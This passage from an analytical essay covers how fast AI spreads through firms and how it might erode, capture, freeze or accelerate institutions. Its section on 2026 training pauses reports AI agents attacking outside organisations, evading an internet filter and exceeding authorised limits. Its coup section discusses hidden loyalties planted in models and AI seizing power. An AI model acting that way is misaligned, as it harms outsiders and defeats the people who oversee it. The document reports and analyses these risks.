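| Cost | Running and checking the AI becomes cheaper than the present method | Energy regulators, export-control agencies |
| Reliability | Errors become rare enough for the task | Standards bodies, professional associations |
| Liability | Someone accepts the cost of the remaining errors | Courts, legislatures, insurers |
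| Regulation | Authorities permit the use | Licensing and approval agencies |
| Reorganisation | Employers change jobs, buildings and procedures | Employment law, unions, public administration |
| Competition | Those who wait start to lose customers or power | Competition authorities, armed forces, government buyers |

The steps interact. Suppose a firm is choosing between an employee and an AI system for writing a report. AI is cheaper when:

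*c* + *r* + *pL* < *w* + *qL*

On the left, *c* is the cost of running the AI, *r* is the cost of having someone check its work, and *p* is the chance that an error gets through. On the right, *w* is the employee's pay for the report and *q* is the chance that an error by the employee gets through. *L* is what the firm loses from each error.

In an invented example, each report costs $1 to run and $15 to check if the AI writes it, or $50 if the employee does. Errors get through in 1% of the AI's reports and 0.5% of the employee's. If each error costs the firm $1,000, the average total per report is $26 for the AI and $55 for the employee. If each error costs $10,000, the totals are $116 and $100, and the firm would keep the employee even if the AI were free to run. Courts and legislators set much of *L* when they decide whether the firm, its software supplier or the customer pays for a mistake,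 so firms in two countries could make opposite choices about the same system.

High accuracy in a test can also hide a reliability problem. *The Adoption Gap as architecture, not Behavior*, a preprint on why hospital staff ignore good models, re-examined 12 published cases. One was a system that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its second version had a discrimination score of 0.82 to 0.92, meaning it would rank a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it 82% to 92% of the time. But only 13% to 26% of its alerts were correct, because few patients had sepsis. In such deployments, clinicians often acknowledge alerts just to dismiss them. Fortune (2025) describes a wider version of the problem, in which organisations leave each user to judge when an AI system is safe to rely on, and adoption stalls.

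Regulation delays deployment by different amounts in different sectors. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, coding assistants became common among software developers within one to four years of release. Medical systems that match human diagnosis in research often need another three to five years for regulatory approval, changes to clinical practice and training.

Reorganising work also costs money. In the example with the lower error cost, the firm saves $29 a report. If it needs 10,000 reports a year and the redesign costs $1 million, the firm recovers the money in about three and a half years. A manager may reasonably wait, especially if a better system might make the redesign obsolete. Waiting becomes more expensive when a competitor has already adopted AI and cut its prices.

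### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case for slow diffusion in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025. Thompson (2026) points out in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that they still grouped AI with major technologies such as electricity, the car and the internet.

They start from the claim that AI produces benefits and harms when people use it, which may be long after developers build it. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference, divides the process into four stages:

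- Researchers develop a method, such as a large language model.
- Companies turn it into a product, such as a code editor.
- Early adopters learn what they can do with it.
- Organisations, laws and habits adapt to it.

Each stage needs its own kind of evidence. Benchmarks measure methods, trials comparing people with and without a tool measure products, surveys measure early adoption, and economic statistics measure adaptation. A model that passes the bar exam has therefore cleared only the first stage, because practicing law is different from answering exam questions.

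Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many of the limits on deployment lie outside the AI system, so improving the system cannot remove them. Air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the 20th century, although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious. AI also enters workplaces that earlier software has already made more efficient, so it often speeds up tasks that were not holding up the work. In law and scientific research, competitors may use AI mainly to outdo each other by producing more filings and papers, with little gain for anyone else.

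Slow adoption can slow the technology itself. Narayanan thinks developers have already used most of what models can learn from the internet, and that AI must now learn by doing. Self-driving cars took decades partly because companies needed experience on real roads to make the cars safe enough to drive on more of them. He concludes that AI's transformative effects will unfold over decades.

Radiology is Narayanan's main example of a failed forecast. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Official projections still show the profession growing for decades. Narayanan doubts that this is because radiologists have some identifiable skill that AI lacks, and suggests that a job may be more than the tasks it contains.

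Narayanan and Kapoor defended the essay in September 2025 in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. Much of the defence concerns the difference between releasing a product and people using it. OpenAI can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day. But almost a year after it released "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used one on any given day. A survey that found most American doctors using AI counted transcribing dictated notes as use. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to about 12% in 2024.

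In their defence of the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also told readers drawn to it by disappointment with GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, that this was a bad reason to agree with it. They expect slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so a breakthrough shouldn't count against them either. Their position is consistent, but only data on AI's use and its effects can test it, and those data arrive late. When asked what the world would look like in 2027, they said it would look much as it did in 2025. They decline to describe 2035 or 2045.

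They accept that they may be wrong, especially if AI systems learn to improve themselves. One of their side predictions, that AI would not forecast geopolitical events meaningfully better than trained people, already looks weaker because an AI won the Metaculus Cup in September 2026. One win in a competition with mixed questions doesn't refute the prediction, and their main argument doesn't depend on what AI can do.

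### Factory electrification as a model

The historical model for slow diffusion comes from the economist Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). It compared the late 1980s, when computers were spreading but measured productivity grew slowly, with the early decades of electric power.

A 19th-century factory usually had one large steam engine or water wheel, which turned long overhead shafts. Belts ran from the shafts to the machines. The machines that needed the most power had to stand close to the engine, so factories often had several storeys, and running one machine meant turning the whole system. Thomas Edison opened his Pearl Street power station in New York in 1882. The first factory owners to buy electric motors mostly replaced the steam engine with one and kept the shafts and belts, which gained them little.

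The large gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983) traces this change between 1880 and 1930. Owners could now arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter single-storey buildings and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But an owner whose old factory still worked had little reason to demolish it. Electric motors did not supply half of the power for American factory machinery until around 1920, about four decades after Pearl Street. David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999) dates the resulting surge in manufacturing productivity to the years after the First World War.

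Electrification therefore supports the claim that productivity gains wait for complementary investment, but it is weaker evidence for any particular length of delay. AI runs on computers and networks that firms already own, and an office can change a procedure faster than a manufacturer can rebuild a mill. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) attributes the quick adoption of AI to this existing infrastructure and the ease of typing a request. Reorganising jobs and assigning responsibility for errors are still slow, even when nothing has to be rebuilt.

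Krugman thinks electrification is a good comparison but would give equal weight to two others: the productivity boom after the Second World War, which came without radical new technology, and the information technology boom, which came from a real breakthrough but faded disappointingly early.

The measured speed of AI's spread also depends on the starting date. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) dates each technology's breakthrough and its first mass standard. For computers, these are the microprocessor (1971) and the IBM PC (1981), and for AI they are AlexNet (2012), the image-recognition program that set off the current wave, and ChatGPT (2022). Both intervals are ten years, and the paper describes the spread of AI at work as fast but not without precedent. Counting from ChatGPT's release instead makes it look unprecedented.

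### The case from rivalry

In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed military-economic adaptationism, an account of why technology can follow a predictable course even though people are free to reject it. States and firms compete, and some ways of organising people and machines bring more wealth or military power than others. Groups that adopt the more effective ways grow, conquer or attract imitators, while the rest fall behind until they adopt them too or no longer have influence. Observers may therefore be able to predict what most surviving competitors will end up using, even if they can't predict any single decision.

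Dafoe offered this to reconcile two schools. Historians who study a technology closely usually find that it could have turned out differently, because users, designers and officials shaped it. Writers who look at whole civilisations over centuries see societies converge on similar tools. Dafoe argued that both can be right, depending on certain conditions, most prominently the scale of analysis. Determinist claims are most plausible for large systems over long periods, and least plausible for one firm's purchase or one country's law.

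Competition must also be strong enough that those who refuse the technology lose out, and the technology must give a real advantage in that competition. After civil war ended in the early 17th century, Japan's rulers restricted firearms and made few improvements to them for two centuries. They had little to fear from domestic rivals and kept most foreigners out. American warships arrived in 1853, and within a few decades Japan had a modern army. A forecaster in 1700 who expected competition to make Japan modernize its weapons would have been right about the outcome but about 150 years too early.

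How quickly firms that use AI take over a market depends on how much faster they grow than their competitors. If they start with 10% of the market and their sales grow 5% a year faster than everyone else's, they need 45 years to reach half the market, assuming no other firm copies them. If their sales grow 20% a year faster, they need 12 years. Imitation shortens both periods. But where there are few competitors, or where an organization has a guaranteed income, as a public agency does, AI use may not start to spread through either competition or imitation.

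Those who expect rapid deployment also argue that AI could remove obstacles to its own adoption. As Sarma and colleagues summarise the argument, a highly capable system might adapt to each organisation and learn on the job, which dynamos could not do. The AI Futures Project, which published a 2025 scenario of rapid progress towards superintelligence, rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that advanced AI will be slow to diffuse in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI similar to earlier technologies. That objection is sound, because a gradual start is compatible with both theories and so can't show which is right.

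Rivalry is a weaker basis for predicting when a technology will be used. *Engines of power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2023) found that electricity's effects on warfare were broad but delayed, because armed forces depended on the wider industrial economy. The delay occurred even though states in that period were competing as hard as any in history. *No True Scotland* collects premodern cases in which societies took surprisingly different technological paths, and argues that more paths were viable than people tend to assume. Premodern societies faced less direct competition than today's AI companies do, so these cases mostly show what happens when Dafoe's scope conditions don't hold.

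### What firms reported in 2025 and 2026

The US Census Bureau surveys about 200,000 businesses every two weeks and has asked them about AI since 2023. Until the autumn of 2025 it asked whether they used AI "in producing goods or services". EIG, an American policy research group, reports that the share answering yes rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025. In November the Bureau began asking about use "in any business function", which includes marketing and accounts, and the share was 17.3%. Most of this increase of nearly three quarters in two months came from the change in wording, so joining the two series would overstate the growth in adoption.

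The share in the new series reached 24.6% in the survey covering 21 September to 4 October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page by the consultancy Kent Applied based on the Bureau's data. In both series the share grew without surging or stalling, at a compound rate of about 4% a month under the old question and a little over 3% a month under the new one.

AI use rose steadily among companies of every size from the time the survey question changed to October 2026, according to *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026). It updates a chart that the investment firm Apollo published in September 2025, in which use at large companies appeared to be falling. That apparent decline rested on a few months of a noisy survey, which was a poor basis for a forecast.

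The share counted as AI users varies widely with the question and the sample. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper, weighted firms by how many people they employ. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Goldman Sachs surveyed graduates of its own training programme for small businesses, as reported in The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026).

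| What the survey counted | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US firms using AI to produce goods or services (EIG) | September 2025 | 10% |
| US firms using AI in any function (Kent Applied) | September–October 2026 | 24.6% |
| The same, firms with at least 250 employees (Willison) | To October 2026 | 40.7% |
| US firms using AI in any function, weighted by employment (*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*) | November 2025–January 2026 | 32% |
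| Firms in four countries (Yotzov and colleagues) | Published in 2026 | 69% |
| Small businesses in Goldman Sachs's programme (The Tribune) | August 2026 | 86% |
| Small businesses in the same programme with AI fully integrated (The Tribune) | August 2026 | 15% |

A forecast that "most firms will use AI by 2027" could therefore already be true or still be far off. Hours of use give a better idea of how heavily people use AI. Narayanan's slides cite an estimate that about 40% of American adults used generative AI but that it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. The executives expected productivity to rise by 1.4% and employment to fall by 0.7% over the next three years.

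Firms have predicted their own adoption fairly well over short periods. At the start of 2025, about 9% planned to use AI within six months, and the Federal Reserve (2026) found that use had reached that level by the end of June. The following winter, 18% reported using AI in response to a new survey question, and firms' plans implied 22% within six months. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put use at no more than 20% up to May. The 22% forecast may therefore have been slightly early, but it was closer than a forecast of no change.

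Dafoe's theory predicts that adopters will outgrow firms that hold back. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* cites data from Revelio Labs, which tracks employment through online profiles, showing that headcount grew faster at firms that had adopted AI. But Yotzov and colleagues found that younger and more productive firms use AI more, and such firms would probably have grown faster anyway. The Revelio data also show that by August 2026, employment of the youngest workers in the most exposed occupations had fallen 20% behind that of their peers.

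Software is a good test because developers adopted AI early and face few regulatory barriers. The MIT Sloan article *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. A bottleneck could produce numbers like these. If writing code takes 36% of the time needed for a release, making it 2.8 times as fast raises releases by 30%. Even instantaneous coding would raise releases by only 56%, because testing, design and approval would take as long as before.

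So far, the evidence on AI use fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow diffusion better than a sudden transformation. Use has also grown steadily in nearly every kind of firm, which is what competition would produce. This evidence is a reason to expect slow effects to continue only if AI does not take over the other steps.

### Policies, incentives and the pauses of 2026

AI companies also decide whether to train and release a system. Several had published safety policies describing when they would not do so, and their commercial incentives were well known. We can use their decisions in 2026 to compare how well the policies and the incentives predicted what they did, although nobody registered predictions in advance and hindsight makes both look clearer than they were.

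Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it dropped the pledge and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A forecaster who looked at the company's incentives rather than the text would have correctly expected it to weaken the pledge before a dangerous model arrived. Company policies, like constitutions, have a hazard rate, which is the chance that one still in force ends in a given period. If a pledge has an even chance of surviving until it matters, and the probability of a pause is 0.8 with the pledge and 0.3 without it, the forecast probability of a pause should be 0.55.

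Incentives were a worse guide in the summer, when two companies paused some of their training despite competing with each other. In July OpenAI found that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August it announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic, whose models had breached three organisations during tests, wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It did so six months after dropping the pledge.

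OpenAI's policy text was a better guide to its next release. Its Preparedness Framework required strong safeguards for a model at the "Critical" level of risk but did not rule out release. On 1 September OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach that level for cyberattacks. It began releasing the model two days later but limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. The policy and the incentive to sell were both reasons to expect a restricted release.

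By 25 September OpenAI had paused again. The Press Trust of India attributed the pause to an agent that had evaded an internet filter during training five days earlier, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government sites over the summer. OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests, according to the Reuters article *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

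All three pauses came after a company learned that its models had broken out of their limits. "If a laboratory's agents attack outsiders, it will pause some training within about six weeks" would have been a good conditional forecast. But three cases from two companies in one season are too few to establish a rule, and a forecaster could not have used policies or incentives to predict the dates of the incidents. Meanwhile, OpenAI's competitors kept releasing models. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, with restricted access at first. Over those weeks it was easier to predict that the industry would keep releasing stronger models than which company would stop.

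## How AI could weaken, capture or freeze institutions

The survival rates of past states and constitutions come from societies in which rulers needed large numbers of people to grow food, pay taxes, fight and keep records. Transformative AI might end that need, so those rates could be a poor guide to what follows. Researchers have described four ways institutions might depart from the historical record. They might stop serving people they no longer depend on. A small group might use AI to take control of them. They might become almost impossible to change. They might also face several generations' worth of upheaval within a few years. A forecaster who accepts all four possibilities still doesn't know whether to raise or lower the historical estimate of institutional stability, because an institution that became almost impossible to change would last longer.

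### Erosion

The fullest account of how institutions might stop serving people comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Their argument has five main premises:

1. Governments and markets serve people partly because they rely on people's labour, taxes and cooperation.
2. AI will become able to replace people in most of these roles.
3. Competition will push firms and states to make the replacement.
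4. Without that reliance, voting and consumer choice will be too weak to keep institutions serving people.
5. Other institutions will not correct the drift.

They conclude that people could permanently lose their influence over society, even if no AI system ever tried to seize power.

The first premise draws on Charles Tilly's 1990 argument that states became more responsive because they needed money and soldiers from their citizens. A government that needs skilled workers has a reason to build schools, and one that needs a motivated army has a reason to extend political rights. South Korea and Taiwan invested in education under autocratic rule and became democracies about two generations later.

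AI could make states less reliant on their people. If AI systems produce most of a country's output, tax revenue will depend less on what citizens can do and earn. A government with automated police and soldiers would have less reason to fear that its forces might refuse an order. If AI systems also draft and interpret the law, citizens may be unable to understand or challenge it without an AI of their own.

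All of this could happen without anyone abolishing an institution. Parliament and the courts could keep sitting while citizens gradually lost influence over what the state did, even if those citizens grew richer. Counting the constitutions that had ended would miss this erosion, so forecasters concerned about it have to ask whether institutions still work, for instance whether the government still changes its conduct when a court rules against it.

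Carvalho (2025) describes a harsher version in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*. He argues that owners of capital have always depended on workers, and that AI and robots could end that dependence. Elites would then have reason to undo 20th-century reforms such as public education, and no reason to support a basic income for people who lose their jobs. He presents this as a tail risk, an extreme and unlikely outcome, but thinks it is becoming more likely.

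An example with invented numbers shows how gradual automation could produce a sudden political change. Suppose a government raises 100 in revenue and would gain 5 by abolishing elections, but protests would then cut the revenue that depends on people by a fifth. If 90 of its revenue depends on people, abolishing elections would cost the government 18, so it has a strong reason to keep them. If only 10 does, the cost is 2. The incentive reverses once the revenue that depends on people falls below 25, even if the economy is changing only gradually at that point.

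The government in this example cares only about money, but real governments also face voters, and the treatment of retired people suggests that votes can count for a lot even without economic power. Pensioners can't strike and mostly pay less tax than they did when they worked, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them. Defenders of the erosion argument can reply that workers support pensions because they expect to receive one, and that no electorate has yet had to defend itself in a state that didn't need anyone's work. Still, pensioners show that a large group can keep a claim on the state without being productive, as long as elections decide who governs.

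The fifth premise concerns attempts to fix the problem, such as taxing AI companies to pay every citizen an income. Kulveit and colleagues think this would replace one weakness with another, because citizens would depend on the state for their income when it no longer depended on their taxes. That is a real danger, although governments have found it hard to abolish benefits that millions of people already receive.

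The evidence for these premises is uneven so far. Historians have documented many rulers who made concessions to taxpayers and soldiers, and AI's steady spread among firms gives some support to the premise about competition. But there is little sign yet that AI is replacing people on the scale the argument needs. Kulveit and colleagues themselves note that labour's share of American output has stayed at around 60% for over a century, and few of the firms that Yotzov and colleagues surveyed had seen AI affect employment. No society has fully tested the fourth premise, but some governments have long had large incomes that depend little on their citizens' work.

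### The test of resource-rich states

In 1970 the economist Hossein Mahdavy used the term "rentier state" for a government that receives large payments from abroad, usually for oil. Such a government can expand without taxing its citizens, which lets it buy off some opponents and coerce others. Later writers summed up the theory as "no representation without taxation". Drago applies the theory to AI in *The Intelligence Curse*. He expects governments and companies that depend on income from AI to neglect ordinary people, as many oil states have done. He builds on Rudolf Laine's argument that AI that can replace labour would weaken the incentives to care about people and entrench those who already hold power.

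If the theory is right, oil wealth should harm democracy. Smith and Waldner reviewed decades of research on whether it does in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*. Most published studies find some harm, but they define and measure it in different ways, so their results can't simply be combined. Some credible studies find no effect, others find one only under certain conditions, and a minority find that oil helps democracy.

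The individual cases are just as mixed. The United States and Canada industrialised with the help of large resource revenues and stayed democratic. Oil revenue arguably sustained democracy in Venezuela for decades. Indonesia and Mexico were major oil producers under long-standing dictatorships, but both became democracies at the end of the 20th century. Since the early 1980s, Latin American oil producers have generally become democratic, while those in the Middle East have stayed autocratic.

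Smith and Waldner conclude that any political curse from oil is mostly confined to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Even there they suspect survivorship bias, which arises when a sample omits similar cases that didn't survive. After they correct for it, they find no evidence of a curse. They still accept that oil can have political effects, but say these differ greatly by region and period.

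Part of the variation may depend on whether a country had strong institutions before it found oil. When Norway discovered oil in the 1960s, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials and a working legal system. It put much of the income into a public fund now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Masi and Ricciuti found in 2019 that most countries became less democratic after finding oil, but that those with fairly strong democracies beforehand did not. If AI income has similar effects, a forecaster should worry less about Denmark than about a country whose courts and tax office are already weak.

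Autocracies with similar resource income can also differ widely in how their people fare. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had a little over $8,000 a year in resource income per person between 1995 and 2014. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per thousand live births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute such differences to the threats rulers face. Oman's sultan came to power during a rebellion and had good reason to buy popular support. If they are right, AI might make rulers less generous, because automated surveillance and policing could remove the threat of rebellion.

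Oil revenue alone doesn't make a regime secure either. The Shah of Iran had enormous oil income but lost power in 1979. The sociologist Theda Skocpol argued that he was weak partly because he had not allied himself with any independent social class.

Together, these cases are good evidence against the claim that a state will abandon its citizens as soon as it can live without their taxes. They are much weaker evidence about the full erosion argument, because oil states still need people to staff their ministries, armies and police, and Norwegians still work and pay tax. Oil also runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries. A state with very capable AI might need neither workers nor soldiers, and no oil producer has been in that position.

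### Capture

Someone trying to seize power illegally has always needed helpers, and helpers can refuse. When Soviet hardliners tried to remove Gorbachev in August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit would not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this safeguard. Their *AI-enabled coups* considers heads of state, military officers and leaders of AI companies as possible plotters, and the reasoning is much the same for each:

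1. A small group can't take or keep a country without the cooperation of many soldiers and officials.
2. AI could eventually do the work of most of those people.
3. The AI systems would obey the group.
4. Nobody else would have systems good enough to stop it in time.

The third and fourth premises could come true in several ways. A head of government might order that military AI systems be built to be loyal to him personally. A company's leader or a few engineers might give a model a hidden loyalty that remains after the government adopts the model. Or one group might have exclusive access to the most capable systems during a critical period.

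The fewer people a coup needs, the more likely it is to succeed. Suppose it needs 200 officers and officials, each has a 2% chance of refusing, and one refusal is enough to stop it. If they decide independently, the coup will succeed less than 2% of the time. If AI reduces the number of people needed to five, it will succeed about 90% of the time. The true difference would be smaller, because conspirators can often work around a few refusals and soldiers watch each other before deciding.

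Copies of one AI model would hardly decide independently, so if one copy obeys an illegal order, the others probably will too. Training a model to refuse such orders would obstruct every plotter who used it, but training it to obey one person would give that person an entire workforce. Davidson and his coauthors therefore recommend rules against using AI for coups, audits for hidden loyalties and wider access to the most capable systems.

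Capture would not require AI to replace most workers. A government could automate its security forces while teachers, farmers and builders kept working as before. Capture could therefore come much earlier than erosion, and without any warning in employment statistics.

A reader of *AI-enabled coups* objected that plotters who replaced people with AI would have to trust the AI with the power they had seized. They couldn't easily use people to control it, so a coup would also make it easier for an AI system to take power for itself. This gives a careful plotter good reason to hesitate, but it is less likely to deter a reckless one or someone who expects a rival to strike first.

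Another reason for doubt is that coups are very rare in rich, long-established democracies, so anyone who predicts one needs strong evidence. The reply is that they are rare partly because so many people would have to cooperate, and AI might change that. But rival parties, courts and regional governments could also use AI to detect a plot. Whether AI favours plotters or defenders depends on who has the better systems at the time.

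Nobody has yet carried out a coup of this kind. The first premise has the most historical support, since refusals by soldiers have stopped real coups. The evidence from 2026 mostly counts against the third for now, since a model like GPT-6.1 Astra, which its own developer couldn't rely on, would be dangerous to use in a coup. On the fourth, safety restrictions like those on GPT-6 Astra's cyber capabilities may have the unwanted side effect of concentrating access.

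### Freezing

AI could also make institutions last far longer than any in history. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), first written in 2022, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI would make it technically possible for an institution to pursue a chosen set of goals for at least millions of years. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person, and the institution they describe would be run by such systems. When an institution or set of values becomes very hard to change for a very long time, this is usually called lock-in.

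The institution would first have to preserve its goals. When laws are written down, later generations still have to guess what the people who wrote them would have thought about new problems. An AI system could store a much fuller account of the founders' views and answer questions about them. Keeping several copies and comparing them would protect the record from damage. If each copy of a piece of data independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, a majority of three copies will be wrong about 0.03% of the time, and a majority of five about 0.001%.

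The institution would then have to keep acting on those goals. Officials have interests of their own, and new experiences may change an AI system's values. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest regularly resetting systems to a tested state, restarting an original copy to judge difficult cases, or having many systems with slightly different histories vote. Voting removes random errors but won't help if every copy has the same flaw, so this part of the argument assumes that designers can already make AI pursue the goals they intend.

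Finally, the institution would have to survive its enemies. The table summarises how Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think AI could remove the main causes of past instability, and gives an objection to each argument.

| Past cause of instability | How it might disappear | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign invasion or influence | A world government or dominant alliance would have no outside rival | The great powers may never agree to form one |
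| Ageing and death of leaders | AI officials would not age, and stored copies could replace them | Ageing may matter less than it seems |
| New technologies that favour new values | A dominant institution could outproduce any faction that gained from them, or halt technical progress | Halting progress could be costly |
| Coups and revolts | Loyal AI forces would not defect and could outnumber any rebels | The systems may not be reliably loyal |

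Researchers disagree about how much the ageing of leaders matters. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and Communist China. An analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that without ageing, the average dictator would have stayed in power only four years longer.

Finnveden and his coauthors claim only that lock-in would be feasible. They think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years if it met no alien civilisation, but they don't estimate how likely anyone is to build such a society. They are most confident about preserving information and preventing disruption, and less so about controlling the AI. Karnofsky had earlier called his own discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" in *Weak point in "most important century"*, a post on his blog, Cold Takes. He had relied partly on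 Riedel's informal notes. *AGI and Lock-in* supplies much of the missing technical detail but leaves the political question of who would agree to such an institution almost as open as before.

One argument for expecting lock-in eventually is that a society has many chances to enter a stable state and few to leave it. If the yearly chance of entering one is 0.1%, the chance within a thousand years is about 63%. This argument is fairly strong over very long periods if the yearly chance does not fall towards zero. It gives almost no reason to expect lock-in within the next twenty years, when the chance would be about 2% at the same yearly rate.

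The risk of freezing can also have little effect on a twenty-year forecast even when it greatly changes a hundred-year one. Suppose an institution has historically had a 2% chance of ending each year, and a forecaster thinks AI is equally likely to raise this to 5% or lower it to 0.2% by freezing the institution. The institution then has a 66% chance of lasting twenty years, almost the same as the 67% implied by the historical rate. Its chance of lasting a century is 41%, compared with 13% at the historical rate.

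An institution can last without being good. *The Intelligence Curse*, the essay series Drago later wrote with Laine, warns that today's power structures could become "permanent and frozen", with no way for anyone to rise. But people might also want to make basic rights permanent, or to fix in place a system that can change only through democratic votes. We have no direct evidence yet that AI can keep any institution stable for even a decade, because no institution has handed its essential work to AI for that long.

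### Speed

Historical hazard rates measure risk per year, which may be the wrong unit if AI changes how much happens in a year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that AI that can do research could produce a century's worth of technical progress in less than ten years. The paper estimates that the total cognitive work done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as the total done by people. Once the two totals are similar, AI would account for most further growth, and research would accelerate greatly.

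To show what this would mean, they imagine everything from 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. In this timeline, the Manhattan Project begins in October 1926 and the United States bombs Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. About 30 newly independent states write constitutions within a year.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect trouble because people and institutions would not speed up as much as technology. If everything sped up equally, history would follow the same course in less time. They compare the mismatch to a century of normal technical progress during which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Official procedures can be slow even in an emergency. In 2020 the American drug regulator held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid-19 vaccine almost a month after the announcement of its trial results, possibly because the regulator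 must give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings.

A forecaster who accepts the premise still has to decide how institutional risk would respond. If risk follows the calendar, ten years is ten years. If it follows the amount of technical change, the institution faces a century's risk in a decade. Most institutions probably fall somewhere in between. Let *φ* be the share of the risk that follows technical change. The number of ordinary years of risk packed into the decade is then:

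*N* = 10 × [(1 − *φ*) + 10*φ*]

The table gives the chance that an institution ends within the ten years. The last column uses the historical rate for national constitutions.

| Share of risk that follows technical change | Equivalent ordinary years | Institution with a 1% yearly hazard | National constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10% | 31% |
| One fifth | 28 | 25% | 64% |
| Half | 55 | 42% | 87% |
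| All | 100 | 63% | 97% |

Even if only a fifth of the risk follows technical change (*φ* = 0.2), the forecast for an institution with a 1% hazard rises from 10% to 25%. Two people who agree completely about AI progress could differ sixfold in their forecasts for the same institution if one sets *φ* at zero and the other sets it at one.

There is no good estimate of *φ*, but the causes of institutional failure give some idea of it. Some causes, such as fixed election dates and the ageing of rulers, follow the calendar, and a ruler still ages only ten years in the fast decade. Other causes, such as new weapons, new media and job losses, depend on the pace of technology. An autocracy whose main danger is a disputed succession should therefore have a lower *φ* than one whose main danger is mass unemployment.

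The true figures could be higher than those in the bottom row of the table. The 20th century had many technical shocks, but people had decades to write new laws and learn from mistakes. A compressed decade would bring the shocks without most of that time. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the Cuban missile crisis, thought that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier. AI advisers might help leaders decide faster, as MacAskill and Moorhouse accept, but people would still have to understand the advice and win support for acting on it.

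Sceptics can reject the premise instead. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that progress would be slower in fields that need long or expensive experiments, such as drug development. Institutions also respond mainly to technologies that people use, so if deployment takes decades, making a century's worth of inventions in ten years would not bring a century's worth of social change in that time. The factor of 10 in the formula should therefore reflect how fast technologies are deployed, which may be much slower than how fast they are discovered.

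Expert opinion somewhat supports the premise, but not for the years just after human-level AI arrives. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the median respondent to the 2023 survey of AI researchers gave a 20% chance of explosive technical progress within two years of human-level AI, and an 80% chance within thirty. These answers had hardly changed since 2016, despite major advances in AI. Respondents may have thought those advances had no bearing on the question, or few of them may have considered it in much detail.

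### How societies push back

The arguments so far have treated society mainly as something AI acts on. Institutional economists, who study how laws, contracts and customs shape economic life, would expect people to respond, and to respond differently in different countries. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička uses their work, along with sociology and psychology, to criticise accounts of gradual AI risk. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes the danger worse, such as companies using their profits to influence politicians, who then let them earn larger profits. He thinks they leave out most of the feedback that would slow the process down.

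Jedlička names several mechanisms that could do this:

- People act on their interpretation of AI, so a widespread belief that it is taking jobs can have political effects even if managers made the layoffs for other reasons.
- Those who lose income or independence may organise, and those whose livelihoods depend on AI may organise against them.
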